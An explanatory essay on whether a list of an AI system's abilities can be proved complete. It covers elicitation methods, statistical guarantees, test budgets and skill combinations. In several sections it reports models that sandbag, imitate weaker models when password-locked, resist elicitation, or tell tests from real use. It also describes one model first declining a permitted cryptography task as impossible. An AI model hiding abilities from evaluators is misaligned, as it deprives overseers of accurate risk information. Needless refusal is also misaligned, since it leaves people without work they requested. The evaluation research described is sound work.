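# Can an inventory of an AI system's abilities ever be shown to be exhaustive?

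## What an exhaustive inventory of abilities would claim

An inventory of abilities is a list of what one AI system can do. Some inventories are broad, with headings such as perception and attention, while others concern a single hazard, such as help with biological weapons. Calling an inventory exhaustive adds the claim that the system can do nothing else of the kind listed. Whether anyone can show this has become a practical question because AI developers and regulators test new models for dangerous abilities and then base decisions on which abilities the tests did not find.

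*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 over Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level of its own risk framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.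 Four weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public account of how it tested the model. By then it had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic kept the preceding model's biological safeguards, and in November it came to the same conclusion about the next version. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that decision but asked what higher score would have changed it. In one of the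 exercises behind the judgement, no report that a team had written with a model's help had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and an outsider cannot tell whether a 5 would have mattered.

European rules also give weight to negative findings. Companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), accept that they will often need state-of-the-art measures unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk, meaning significant harm that stems from the most powerful abilities of such models. Signatories must also set measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, before deciding on a release. They should go ahead only when every systemic risk is acceptable, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Placing a model in a low tier therefore implies that it lacks the abilities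 that define the higher ones.

### Abilities, tasks and conditions

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a system's capabilities, or abilities, as the range of tasks or functions it can perform and how competently it can perform them. That works as a brief explanation, but anyone who wants to prove something about a list of abilities also needs to know which tasks count and what success on them means.

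*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability formally. An item is a single question or situation that a tester puts to the model. A task consists of a rule for drawing items and a judge that marks each response, for instance as pass or fail. A task family, T, is the set of all the tasks a claim is about. A capability is any quantity that depends only on how the model responds across all of T. In the paper's example, addition, each item asks for the sum of two whole numbers, the judge marks the answer right or wrong, and the family contains every pair of whole numbers. Nobody could finish that test, but the model's ability to add is still a definite fact about the model, and a finite test is an attempt to infer it.

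The choice of quantity matters a lot. Suppose a model correctly adds every pair of numbers below 1,000 except one. There are a million such pairs, so its average error is one in a million. Its worst-case error, the highest error rate on any single task in the family, is 100 percent. Both figures count as capabilities under the definition, and someone who reports that "the model can add" usually doesn't say which they mean.

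To list such a quantity as an ability, one has to set a success threshold and fix the conditions, such as the prompt, the tools and the budget of time or computing power. An ability is therefore success on a stated family of tasks, at a stated rate, under stated conditions. The conditions are easy to forget. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes the case of Kalamang, a language with about a hundred speakers that very probably never appeared in any major model's training data. Researchers at Google DeepMind put a grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang into Gemini's prompt, and the model translated from Kalamang into English. "Gemini can translate Kalamang" is true with the books in the prompt and presumably false without them. GPT-4 also seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers gave it scaffolding, which is extra software around a model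 that helps it with a task.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), offer a different definition, on which a system can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The two definitions can give different results when a model sandbags, or performs below its abilities on a test. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model still has the ability. On Wu and colleagues' definition, that depends on whether the task family includes any situation in which the model performs at full strength. A tester worried about danger will want to include such situations, and so needs to know what they are.

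An ability also differs from an action. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) illustrates this with a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player must defeat a monster called Ganon and leave through a door with a key. The agent's actions are keystrokes. A complete list of keystrokes is easy to write but tells a reader almost nothing about what the agent can do, since a hopeless player and an expert have the same keys. "Defeat Ganon" is an ability, and the agent has it only because of how it plans or what it has learned. An update to its algorithm could add or remove the ability without changing the keys. A language model's actions are the fragments of text it can emit, and an engineer can list all of those too.

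Verma and colleagues write each ability as preconditions paired with effects. For example, if the monster is alive and next to the player, the player can bring about a state in which the monster is dead and its square is empty. This fits the scheme of task families fairly well. The family contains every game position that meets the preconditions, and the required success rate is 100 percent.

### Sound lists and complete lists

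An inventory is sound if the system has every ability on it, and complete if it contains every ability the system has within some scope. The scope is the set of candidate abilities under consideration. Verma and colleagues set a strict standard for soundness in their game agents, counting an ability only if the agent can produce its effects from every position that satisfies its preconditions.

To claim that an inventory is complete is to claim that the system lacks every ability in scope that the list omits, at the stated threshold and under the stated conditions. Suppose the scope contains ten candidate abilities and the inventory names four. The inventory is sound if the system has those four, and complete if it lacks the other six. If the scope contained a thousand candidates, calling the same inventory complete would mean claiming that the system lacks the other 996. If the scope were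 endless, it would mean claiming that the system lacks endlessly many abilities.

It is easy to make an inventory sound or complete if it doesn't have to be both. An empty list is sound, and a list of everything in scope is complete. A cautious developer can use the second approach by treating an ability as present whenever it cannot show the ability to be absent. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra in August. The drawback is that false entries lead to safeguards and delays that the model may not have needed.

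Anthropic's judgement on weapons is a small inventory. It covers two possible entries, CB-1 and CB-2, and includes only CB-1. Further testing could directly strengthen the claim that CB-1 belongs on the list by producing more cases in which the model helps. Anthropic hedged the second claim, that nothing else belongs on the list, which rests on what testers looked for and did not see.

A broad list of AI abilities need not claim to be exhaustive. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) divides the cognitive abilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 subskills. Each domain's definition names its main target but does not aim to cover every associated construct, and the domains overlap because a complex performance may draw on several. A tester could use this scheme as the vocabulary for an inventory, score a model on all 91 subskills, and call the result complete relative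 to those 91, but the model might still be able to do something that none of them describes.

### A delivery robot and a general-purpose model

What an exhaustive inventory claims depends on its scope. An imaginary delivery robot moves a parcel among three rooms. Its owner describes it in a fixed vocabulary that covers only which room the robot is in and whether the parcel is in a given room or in the robot's grip. The robot has three possible locations and the parcel has four, which makes 12 situations. An ability in this vocabulary is the power to turn one situation into another, so there are 12 × 11 = 132 candidates. Once someone fixes the properties and the objects, only finitely many changes remain to consider, a fact Verma and colleagues rely on in their work on discovering abilities.

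The owner can now make a bounded claim that specifies the version of the system, the task family, the conditions of use and the tolerated error. For example, the owner might claim that the robot, with its current software, on a clear floor and with ten minutes per attempt, can bring about these 90 changes at least 95 times in 100, and none of the other 42 at that rate. It is clear what would make this claim false. The claim covers only changes that the vocabulary can describe, and the vocabulary has no words for scratching the floor or blocking a fire door. The inventory could therefore be complete even if the robot can do both.

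The second system is a general-purpose language model with tools, such as a web browser and a program that runs code the model writes. People use it for tasks its developer never listed and keep connecting new tools to it. An unbounded claim leaves at least one of the four elements open. "This model cannot help anyone build a weapon, whatever the prompt" leaves the conditions open. "This model has no dangerous abilities beyond the ones listed" leaves the task family open as well, unless someone has said which abilities count as dangerous.

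Leaving the conditions open makes it easier for an inventory to establish that an ability is present and much harder to establish that one is absent. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". The phrase is vague, but one set of tools that works is enough to make the statement true. The claim "There are no tools with which this model could do it" would have to hold for every tool that exists and every tool that someone will build next year.

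The European code narrows the conditions according to who is likely to try to elicit an ability, that is, to get the system to show it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires a signatory's elicitation to match both the abilities of potential misusers and the use the signatory expects of the model. Testers may have to vary the computing power available for each answer, the scaffolding and tools, and the wording of prompts, or fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). The claim that nobody can get the model to do something then narrows to the claim that nobody with these resources can, which is more manageable but depends on a correct guess about the misusers.

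Companies usually want to draw a wider conclusion than a bounded result establishes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make this point about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Such arguments often rely on the premise that if a model does not show an ability in tests, it likely cannot cause harm with it. This premise extends the results of some tests under some conditions to the world at large, and it needs its own justification.

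### What a sample of tests can guarantee

A tester's access to a system partly determines what the tester can establish. Black-box access covers only the system's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also covers its internals, such as the numerical weights set by training and the activity they produce while the model works. CeSIA mentions one of the levels in between, where outside evaluators may observe a model's internal activity but not alter its weights. Wu and colleagues assume a pure black box, in which the evaluator can neither inspect the model nor retrain it.

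Black-box testing supports one kind of guarantee well. If a tester draws tasks at random from a stated distribution (a rule that gives each task its chance of selection), the tester can use the results to draw conclusions about the tasks not drawn. The standard form is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on tasks from that distribution is at most ε. Here ε is the error the tester will tolerate, and δ is the risk that an unlucky sample misleads the tester.

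A tester draws 300 of the million addition problems independently, with every problem equally likely on each draw, and the model answers all 300 correctly. If the model were wrong on at least 1 percent of the million, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. The tester can therefore report an error rate below 1 percent, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The 5 percent describes the procedure, which will pass a model that is wrong on at least 1 percent of the problems no more than one time in twenty.

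The reasoning used no facts about how the model works, so it would hold equally for a pocket calculator, and this is the great strength of random sampling. But an error rate below 1 percent still allows nearly 10,000 wrong sums. The model could fail on every pair of numbers below 99 (9,801 pairs), and the tester's report would still be true. The report also covers only sums of numbers below 1,000, with every pair equally likely to be drawn. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about security tests. A model that answers 60 percent of a standard set of questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but problems in real use do not come from the set.

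The delivery robot's owner can draw at random from the 132 possible changes, or try them all several times each. For the general-purpose model, nobody has listed the abilities from which a tester would draw. Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the whole task family in advance. They leave for future work the case in which the family is only partly specified or the evaluator must first learn it, which is the case facing anyone who tries to list everything a general-purpose model can do.

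## How a claim that an ability is absent is justified

A tester who reports that a model lacks an ability has usually seen the model fail at some tasks. How strongly those failures support the report depends on which methods the tester used to draw the ability out, and on how likely those methods were to work if the model had it.

### What "can" and "cannot" mean

Let E be the set of elicitation methods that a claim allows. Each method e in E fixes a prompt, a set of tools, a budget and any further training. Let s(e) be the model's success rate on the task family under e, and let r be the success rate that the claim requires.

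- "The model can do it" means that at least one way works: ∃e ∈ E, s(e) ≥ r.
- "The model cannot do it" means that no way works: ∀e ∈ E, s(e) < r.

The claims that a system can and cannot do a task are negations of each other. One elicitation method that works is enough to show that the system can do the task, as one working set of tools would be for Astra. But even a thousand failures don't show that it cannot if E contains a method that nobody has tried.

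This is feasible when E is small. If a claim covers three fixed prompts, each with and without a web browser, E has six members, and the tester can run enough tasks under each one to estimate the success rate. But if the claim is meant to hold "whatever the prompt", E is enormous. For a model that reads text as fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^100 possible prompts of only 20 fragments.

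Occasionally one argument covers all of E. A program on a computer with no network connection cannot send an email, whatever anyone types into it, so nobody needs to test individual prompts. No such barrier stops a language model from writing an exploit or planning an experiment, so testers have to rely on trials.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, draw a related distinction between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it performs well on representative inputs. It possesses the ability if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not itself supply the ability. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. By that standard, Gemini's book-aided translations from Kalamang probably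 would not show that it possesses the ability to translate the language. An ability is hidden from a developer if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the developer does not know which.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, since a hard-to-find prompt that elicits it might always exist. The word "reasonable" also leaves the boundary of E vague, so two testers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the ability is absent.

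### Failures that were not attempts

Sometimes a model fails at a task because it did not attempt it. Harding and Sharadin build their account of ability around this possibility in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their definition, a model can do something if, under some set of background conditions, such as a prompting strategy, it reliably succeeds when it tries. They use "tries" as shorthand for producing output that is best explained as directed at the task, without assuming that the model has a will.

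They also propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is trying to add, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "What is" with "What is the sum of" should not. A model can pass this test and still add incorrectly. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question is would answer this one correctly without trying to add, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

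Harding and Sharadin would evaluate a model by asking it many questions under several sets of conditions, discarding every output that was not an attempt, and calculating the success rate among the rest. If a model refuses 80 of 100 questions, attempts 20 and gets 18 right, ordinary scoring gives it 18 percent, while their method gives it 90 percent. If it refused all 100, the test would provide no evidence about the ability. They caution against drawing conclusions when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, so the 90 percent would need more support.

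Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, to improve on the best known attacks on weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. At first the model would not attempt the problem, on the grounds that improvement was impossible. The researcher replied that models tend to believe this and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own working set-up to search for new ideas. After several more short prompts and days of work, it found an attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A tester who had scored the first runs as failures would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked this ability.

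Even a genuine attempt can fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability. Harding and Sharadin compare this to an expert on Ming vases who misjudges a forgery in bad light but still has the skill. Similarly, a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another that lets it reason step by step. Their definition therefore requires only that there be *some* set of background conditions in which the model succeeds when it tries. Their evaluation procedure concludes that the model lacks the ability if no such set exists, but a tester can try only several sets. A negative result covers the conditions tested, and extending it to the rest requires a further argument.

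Two kinds of model cause trouble for this account, the first being a model that never tries. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt ever led a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin can handle this case by also requiring that some action practically available to the model would typically lead to the result. But to show that no such action is available, a tester would again have to search all the prompts.

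The other is a model that hides an ability by imitating a weaker model. Its wrong answers change when the numbers change but stay the same when only the wording changes, so it passes the behavioural test and its failures look genuine. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour will not always show what an output is directed at, and suggest that evaluators may then have to look inside the model.

### How far a failed test should move an estimate

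People often object to negative test results by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That is true of proof, but a failed test can still be strong evidence. How strong depends on d, the chance that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it. If p is the tester's probability beforehand that the model has the ability, and the test never reports an ability that isn't there, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a failure:

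P(ability | failure) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 0.2, so that out of 1,000 models, 200 have the ability and 800 lack it. A test with a detection chance of 0.9 detects the ability in 180 of the 200 and misses it in 20. Those 20 fail the test along with the 800 that lack the ability, so a model that fails has a 20 in 820 chance of having it, or about 2.4 percent. With a detection chance of 0.3, the test misses the ability in 140 of the 200, and a model that fails has a 140 in 940 chance of having it, or about 14.9 percent.

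The two testers could both report, "We tested for the ability and did not find it," but one result lowers the probability that the system has the ability from 20 percent to less than 3, while the other barely changes it. A test that could never have found the ability would leave the probability at 20 percent.

The tester usually does not know d. Someone who thinks that 0.9 and 0.3 are equally likely should use their average, 0.6, which gives 80 in 880, or about 9.1 percent. Repeating the test helps only if a new run could succeed where the last one failed, which is impossible if the prompt always triggers a refusal.

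Ordinary testing problems also lower d. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against inferring a missing ability from a single failed question, because the model may have had an unlucky run, the wording may have been ambiguous, or the scoring software may have misread the answer. It recommends looking for a consistent pattern across groups of similar questions.

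Some failures are evidence that the ability is present. Someone who knows nothing about a subject should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 5 would suggest that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them, and neuropsychologists have long used this principle to detect feigned impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied it to small language models that were told to underperform. The models mostly favoured particular answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers, so a below-chance score is an unreliable sign of deliberate underperformance.

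### Measuring the chance of detection

A tester who sends a bare prompt can miss much of what a model can do. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways of getting more out of a finished model, including better prompts, tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning. It estimated how much computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. Most techniques were equivalent to using more than five times as much, and some to more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Testing a model without these techniques therefore meant, in effect, testing a considerably weaker system.

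These gains show that elicitation matters, but they do not give a value for d. To find one, a researcher has to take models known to have an ability they do not show, and count how often a method brings it out. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training a capable model to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

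The researchers did this for a toy task, code, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of programming errors. When the model had to write a long answer, fine-tuning it on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example carries less information. Training on one subject often restored performance on other subjects that the researchers had locked.

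Demonstrations from a weaker model that often made mistakes worked less well. Performance ended up above that model's level but often far below the level reached with the password, however many examples the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. This often worked for code and for explaining errors, but it worked worse in mathematics, where the imitated model was so bad that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

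These failures matter most for the abilities that worry developers. If a model can do something that no human expert can, nobody can write good demonstrations of it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), a follow-up with password-locked models, also found that fine-tuning worked best, so a tester who is only allowed to send prompts should assume a lower d than one who is allowed to train the model.

Later studies applied more determined testing to models built to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which hid abilities during tests, and a team of auditors try to identify which ones did. The auditors classified one of the five correctly when they were not allowed to train the models and two when they were, which is still worse than guessing. Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden abilities, but fine-tuning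 on one correct demonstration restored full performance in every model that was hiding them.

The auditors still struggled because the same training sometimes improved honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less for an inventory, because an ability that one demonstration brings out belongs on the list whether or not the model was concealing it, as long as the claim allows that much training. A more serious limitation is that the demonstration had to come from the task being tested, since training on other tasks did not remove the underperformance. The method therefore helps only with abilities that the tester has already thought of.

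Success in such experiments may also overstate d. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models trained to underperform can resist elicitation by reinforcement learning. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), the abilities of earlier password-locked models were so easy to elicit that a method's success with them may reflect the weakness of the lock. If a tester measures a detection chance of 0.9 on easy cases and uses it for a case where the true figure is 0.3, they will report a 2.4 percent chance that the ability is present instead of the correct 14.9 percent.

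### Why the budget belongs in the claim

The AES attack was one of two main results in Anthropic's July 2026 report. The other concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme that its designers had submitted as a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found a way to recover its secret keys much faster than any known method, effectively halving the key strength. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations in an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

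Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees. Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and published papers. An Anthropic researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography gave occasional advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another copy kept working on it, so it was not lost.

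Suppose an evaluator had given the model an hour and $1,000, seen no attack, and written that it "cannot find serious flaws in HAWK". That conclusion would have been false, even though the evaluator had accurately reported seeing no attack. A defensible version would name the model, the number of copies, the tools, the human help and the spending limit, and claim only that the model found no attack under those conditions. A reader could then see that the claim offers little reassurance about an attacker with a hundred times the money.

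*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) varied how much computing power models could use on a task. It found that low-budget tests may miss abilities that appear only at larger budgets, and may miss more of them as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that about 8 percent of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and some required up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent.

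Spending more money does not always improve performance. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of offensive challenges, where they allowed longer exploration and more chances to recover from mistakes. On a defensive task, investigating an attack from logs, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement and often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the key piece of information. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examined.

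Such a plateau is evidence, but not proof, that the model has reached its limit. If success has stopped rising between 10 million and 50 million tokens, another 50 million may well add little. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives some reason for caution, because the agents it tested kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though with shrinking gains.

A plateau may also be specific to one strategy. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents whose job was to improve other models. On harder tasks, the agents used extra tokens to refine their initial approach instead of switching to a better one. The AES episode looks similar. More of the same fruitless searching would probably not have helped, but a message that took almost no resources did. A flat curve is therefore decent evidence that more resources would not help the same set-up, but much weaker evidence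 that a different prompt or division of labour would not help.

### When an absence claim expires

Even a careful claim that an ability is absent covers only one version of a system under stated conditions, and those conditions change. Suppose a tester has shown that a model cannot complete a task with a calculator and a text editor, and its developer then connects it to a web browser. The result still holds for the old tools, but the browser adds ways to elicit the ability that nobody has tested.

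Adding a tool such as a browser leaves the inventory's existing entries valid, because the model can still do those things with the tool switched off. But the claim that it has no other abilities is no longer justified. Memory that carries over between sessions has a similar effect, since a model that runs out of context in one session may finish the task over five. Further training can remove abilities as well as add them, so claims that an ability is present and claims that one is absent both need checking again.

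Harding and Sharadin would say that the last case involves a different model. They identify a model by its architecture and weights, so they count a fine-tuned model as a new one, and likewise a model with sufficiently complex scaffolding. On this view, the old absence claim may remain true forever, but it concerns a system that people no longer use. They add that if a little fine-tuning produces an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

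The developer does not control all of these changes. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed are cheap compared with training a model, so many other people can apply them after release. A claim that a released model lacks an ability should therefore include a date and a description of the later additions that would void it.

Published research often leaves this out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. It estimates that 52.5 percent of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general, although the papers tested particular models. Only 18.4 percent of the full texts give the date of testing. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, 21.2 percent of the full texts disclose whether it was on.

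The models were also often out of date when the researchers tested them. On an index of general ability, the median paper's models trailed the best public model of the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor describe how a study of one small model, with no tools and no reasoning mode, could become the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". They did not rerun the tests on newer models, so their audit does not show how many of the negative findings would change.

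### Re-testing only what may have changed

Repeating every test after every update would take a lot of work. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes a way to avoid this for planning agents. In its example, a rover could collect a rock sample whenever its battery was at least half charged, but after an update it needed a full battery. Mission planners who didn't know this would send it out on half a charge and get no samples.

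The method starts from a complete description of the old rover. For every action and every relevant property, such as "the battery is half charged", one entry records whether the property must be true, must be false or makes no difference before the action. Another records whether the action makes the property true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged. The researchers then observe the updated rover. If it performs an action in a situation that the old description ruled out, the corresponding entries may no longer be correct.

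Lost abilities are harder to spot, because an agent that can no longer do something may never attempt it. Nayyar and colleagues therefore require the agent to reach its goals in as few steps as possible, and compare its route with the shortest one under the old description. If the agent's route is longer, the agent has probably lost an ability, and they suspect the first action where the routes differ.

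Finally, the method questions the agent about the suspect entries. Each question specifies a starting situation and a sequence of actions, and a simulator shows how far the agent gets and where it ends up. The method discards any candidate description that is inconsistent with the answers.

In the rover test, the description had 402 entries. When half of them had changed, the method needed 61 questions on average. Verma and colleagues' earlier method, which asks about every entry, needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. In the smallest test, with 20 entries, the figures were 6.5 and 15.

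Asking fewer questions can leave changes undetected. The researchers watched a single run of ten actions and treated an entry as suspect only if the run conflicted with the old description. If the rover had gained an ability that the run never touched, the old "cannot" would have stayed, untested. When every entry had changed, the updated descriptions were at least 50 percent accurate, whereas asking about everything produced fully accurate ones. The method also assumes that the old and new agents can share one vocabulary, that observers can see the whole situation, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

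A general-purpose model has no such table. A tester who connects one to a browser can apply the same idea by repeating the tests that web access seems likely to affect, such as those that depend on finding specialist information. But the tester has to guess which tests those are, and a wrong guess leaves an ability listed as absent when the model now has it.

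## How abilities are counted, and why the count is open-ended

An inventory is complete only relative to some way of telling abilities apart. Arithmetic could be one entry, four entries (one for each basic operation), or a separate entry for every pair of numbers that someone might ask a model to add, in which case the list never ends. The model behaves the same way under all three schemes, but the claim that the inventory is complete means something different under each.

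### One entry or many

Wu and colleagues define an ability relative to a family of tasks, and under their definition any group of problems can be a family. Three addition problems form seven groups: three with one problem, three with two, and one with all three. The million addition problems that use two whole numbers below 1,000 form 2^1,000,000 − 1 groups, a number with 301,030 digits. Hardly anyone would want an inventory entry for "17 + 4 and 803 + 256", but someone has to decide which groups deserve an entry, and testing the model can't settle that decision.

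A short description can sometimes determine everything on an endless list, so an endless list is not always a problem. Someone who knows a model's success rate on each problem can calculate its rate on any group of problems. A single proof that a program adds correctly would cover infinitely many pairs of numbers.

Coarse entries make a list easy to complete. If the only candidate is "produces text", an inventory with that one entry is sound and complete for any language model, but the reader learns almost nothing from it. Coarse entries can also hide abilities. Suppose the scope includes "translation into English", scored as the average success rate across ten languages, with a threshold of 90 percent. A model that succeeds 95 percent of the time on two of the languages and 5 percent on the other eight averages 23 percent, so an inventory that omits translation is correct. If a tester splits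 the entry by language, the same inventory of the same model is missing two abilities.

### Combinations of basic skills

One way to keep the list short is to name only basic skills and treat everything else as a combination of them. The number of combinations grows quickly, however. From 100 skills, one can choose a set of five in

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

ways. Counting sets of every size gives 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

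A list of the 100 skills would still be enough if any model that had each skill could also combine them. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could in *Skill-Mix*. They chose 101 language skills, such as metaphor and common logical fallacies. Each had a Wikipedia entry or listing, so that it would appear in every model's training data. They also chose 100 fairly rare topics. A typical prompt asked for at most two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and a particular form of logical inference. To get full marks, a text had to show every skill, stay on topic, make sense and keep to the length limit. For the scores below, GPT-4 graded all the texts, including its own, and the researchers checked some of its grades by hand.

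GPT-4 got full marks on 94 percent of combinations with two skills, 68 percent with three, 52 percent with four and 36 percent with five, counting the best of three attempts. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, a weaker model, dropped from 28 percent with two skills to 2 percent with three.

Some decline is expected, because each added requirement is another chance to fail. Suppose that in each attempt GPT-4 had met each requirement independently 90.5 percent of the time. A text with two skills has five requirements (the two skills, topic, sense and length), so at least one of three attempts would have earned full marks about 94 percent of the time. A text with five skills has eight requirements, and the figure would have been about 83 percent. The actual figure was 36 percent, which suggests that combining skills is difficult in its own right. A tester who had confirmed every skill separately would have greatly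 overestimated what the model could do with five at once.

Yu and colleagues also argue that GPT-4 produced combinations of skills that were absent from its training text. In the strictest version of the test, they removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. GPT-4 got full marks on 12 percent of the five-skill combinations. From the frequency of the skills and topics in a large body of training text, they estimated that at most about 7 percent of such combinations had appeared in it. Even if GPT-4 had succeeded on all of those, more than a third of its successes would have been on new combinations. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently of one another in ordinary text, which the researchers checked only for pairs.

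These scores are three years old and do not indicate where current models would fail. Further training can also change them. In preliminary results from Yu and colleagues, fine-tuning on texts that combine skills raised scores somewhat. To test whether models learn only to combine the skills in such texts or learn something more general, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned models on texts with one, two or three skills, then asked them for texts with up to five, including skills absent from the fine-tuning texts. Where the training generalizes, a single round adds many combinations at once, without anyone having to think of them beforehand.

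A few hundred random runs are enough to estimate how often a model succeeds on a random set of five skills, but they are unlikely to include any particular set. If exactly one of the 75,287,520 combinations were dangerous, a tester who tried 100 at random would have about a 1 in 750,000 chance of including it.

### Abilities that appear only when components are joined

Separate systems can combine in the same way. Spera (2026) proved in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two components can together reach a forbidden ability that neither can reach alone. Spera models a system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules by which some capabilities jointly produce others. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that results from applying the rules to A until nothing new appears.

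The smallest case has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, by which u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Suppose f is the ability that the operator wants to prevent. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which does not contain f.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which does not contain f.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which does.

Spera's example of a travel assistant has 12 capabilities and eight rules. A component that can only interpret a customer's request gains three more capabilities from the rules, which are searching for flights, searching for hotels and checking visa requirements. A component that can only look up the customer's profile gains none. The two components have five capabilities between them when listed separately but all 12 when joined, because the system can use the profile and the search results together to compare prices, which then allows it to book. If the operator had forbidden the system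 to book flights, checking each component separately would not have revealed the violation.

A pair can reach something that neither member could reach alone only if some rule needs at least two inputs. If every rule had a single input, one member alone could already reach anything the pair could.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and security researchers have long known that an attacker can combine harmless permissions into a harmful one. The model is also simple, since a capability is either present or absent and is never lost once gained. It is still useful for inventories because it shows how merging two complete lists can produce an incomplete one. In the model, a system built from two components has every ability listed in their inventories, but it may also have abilities that neither component has alone.

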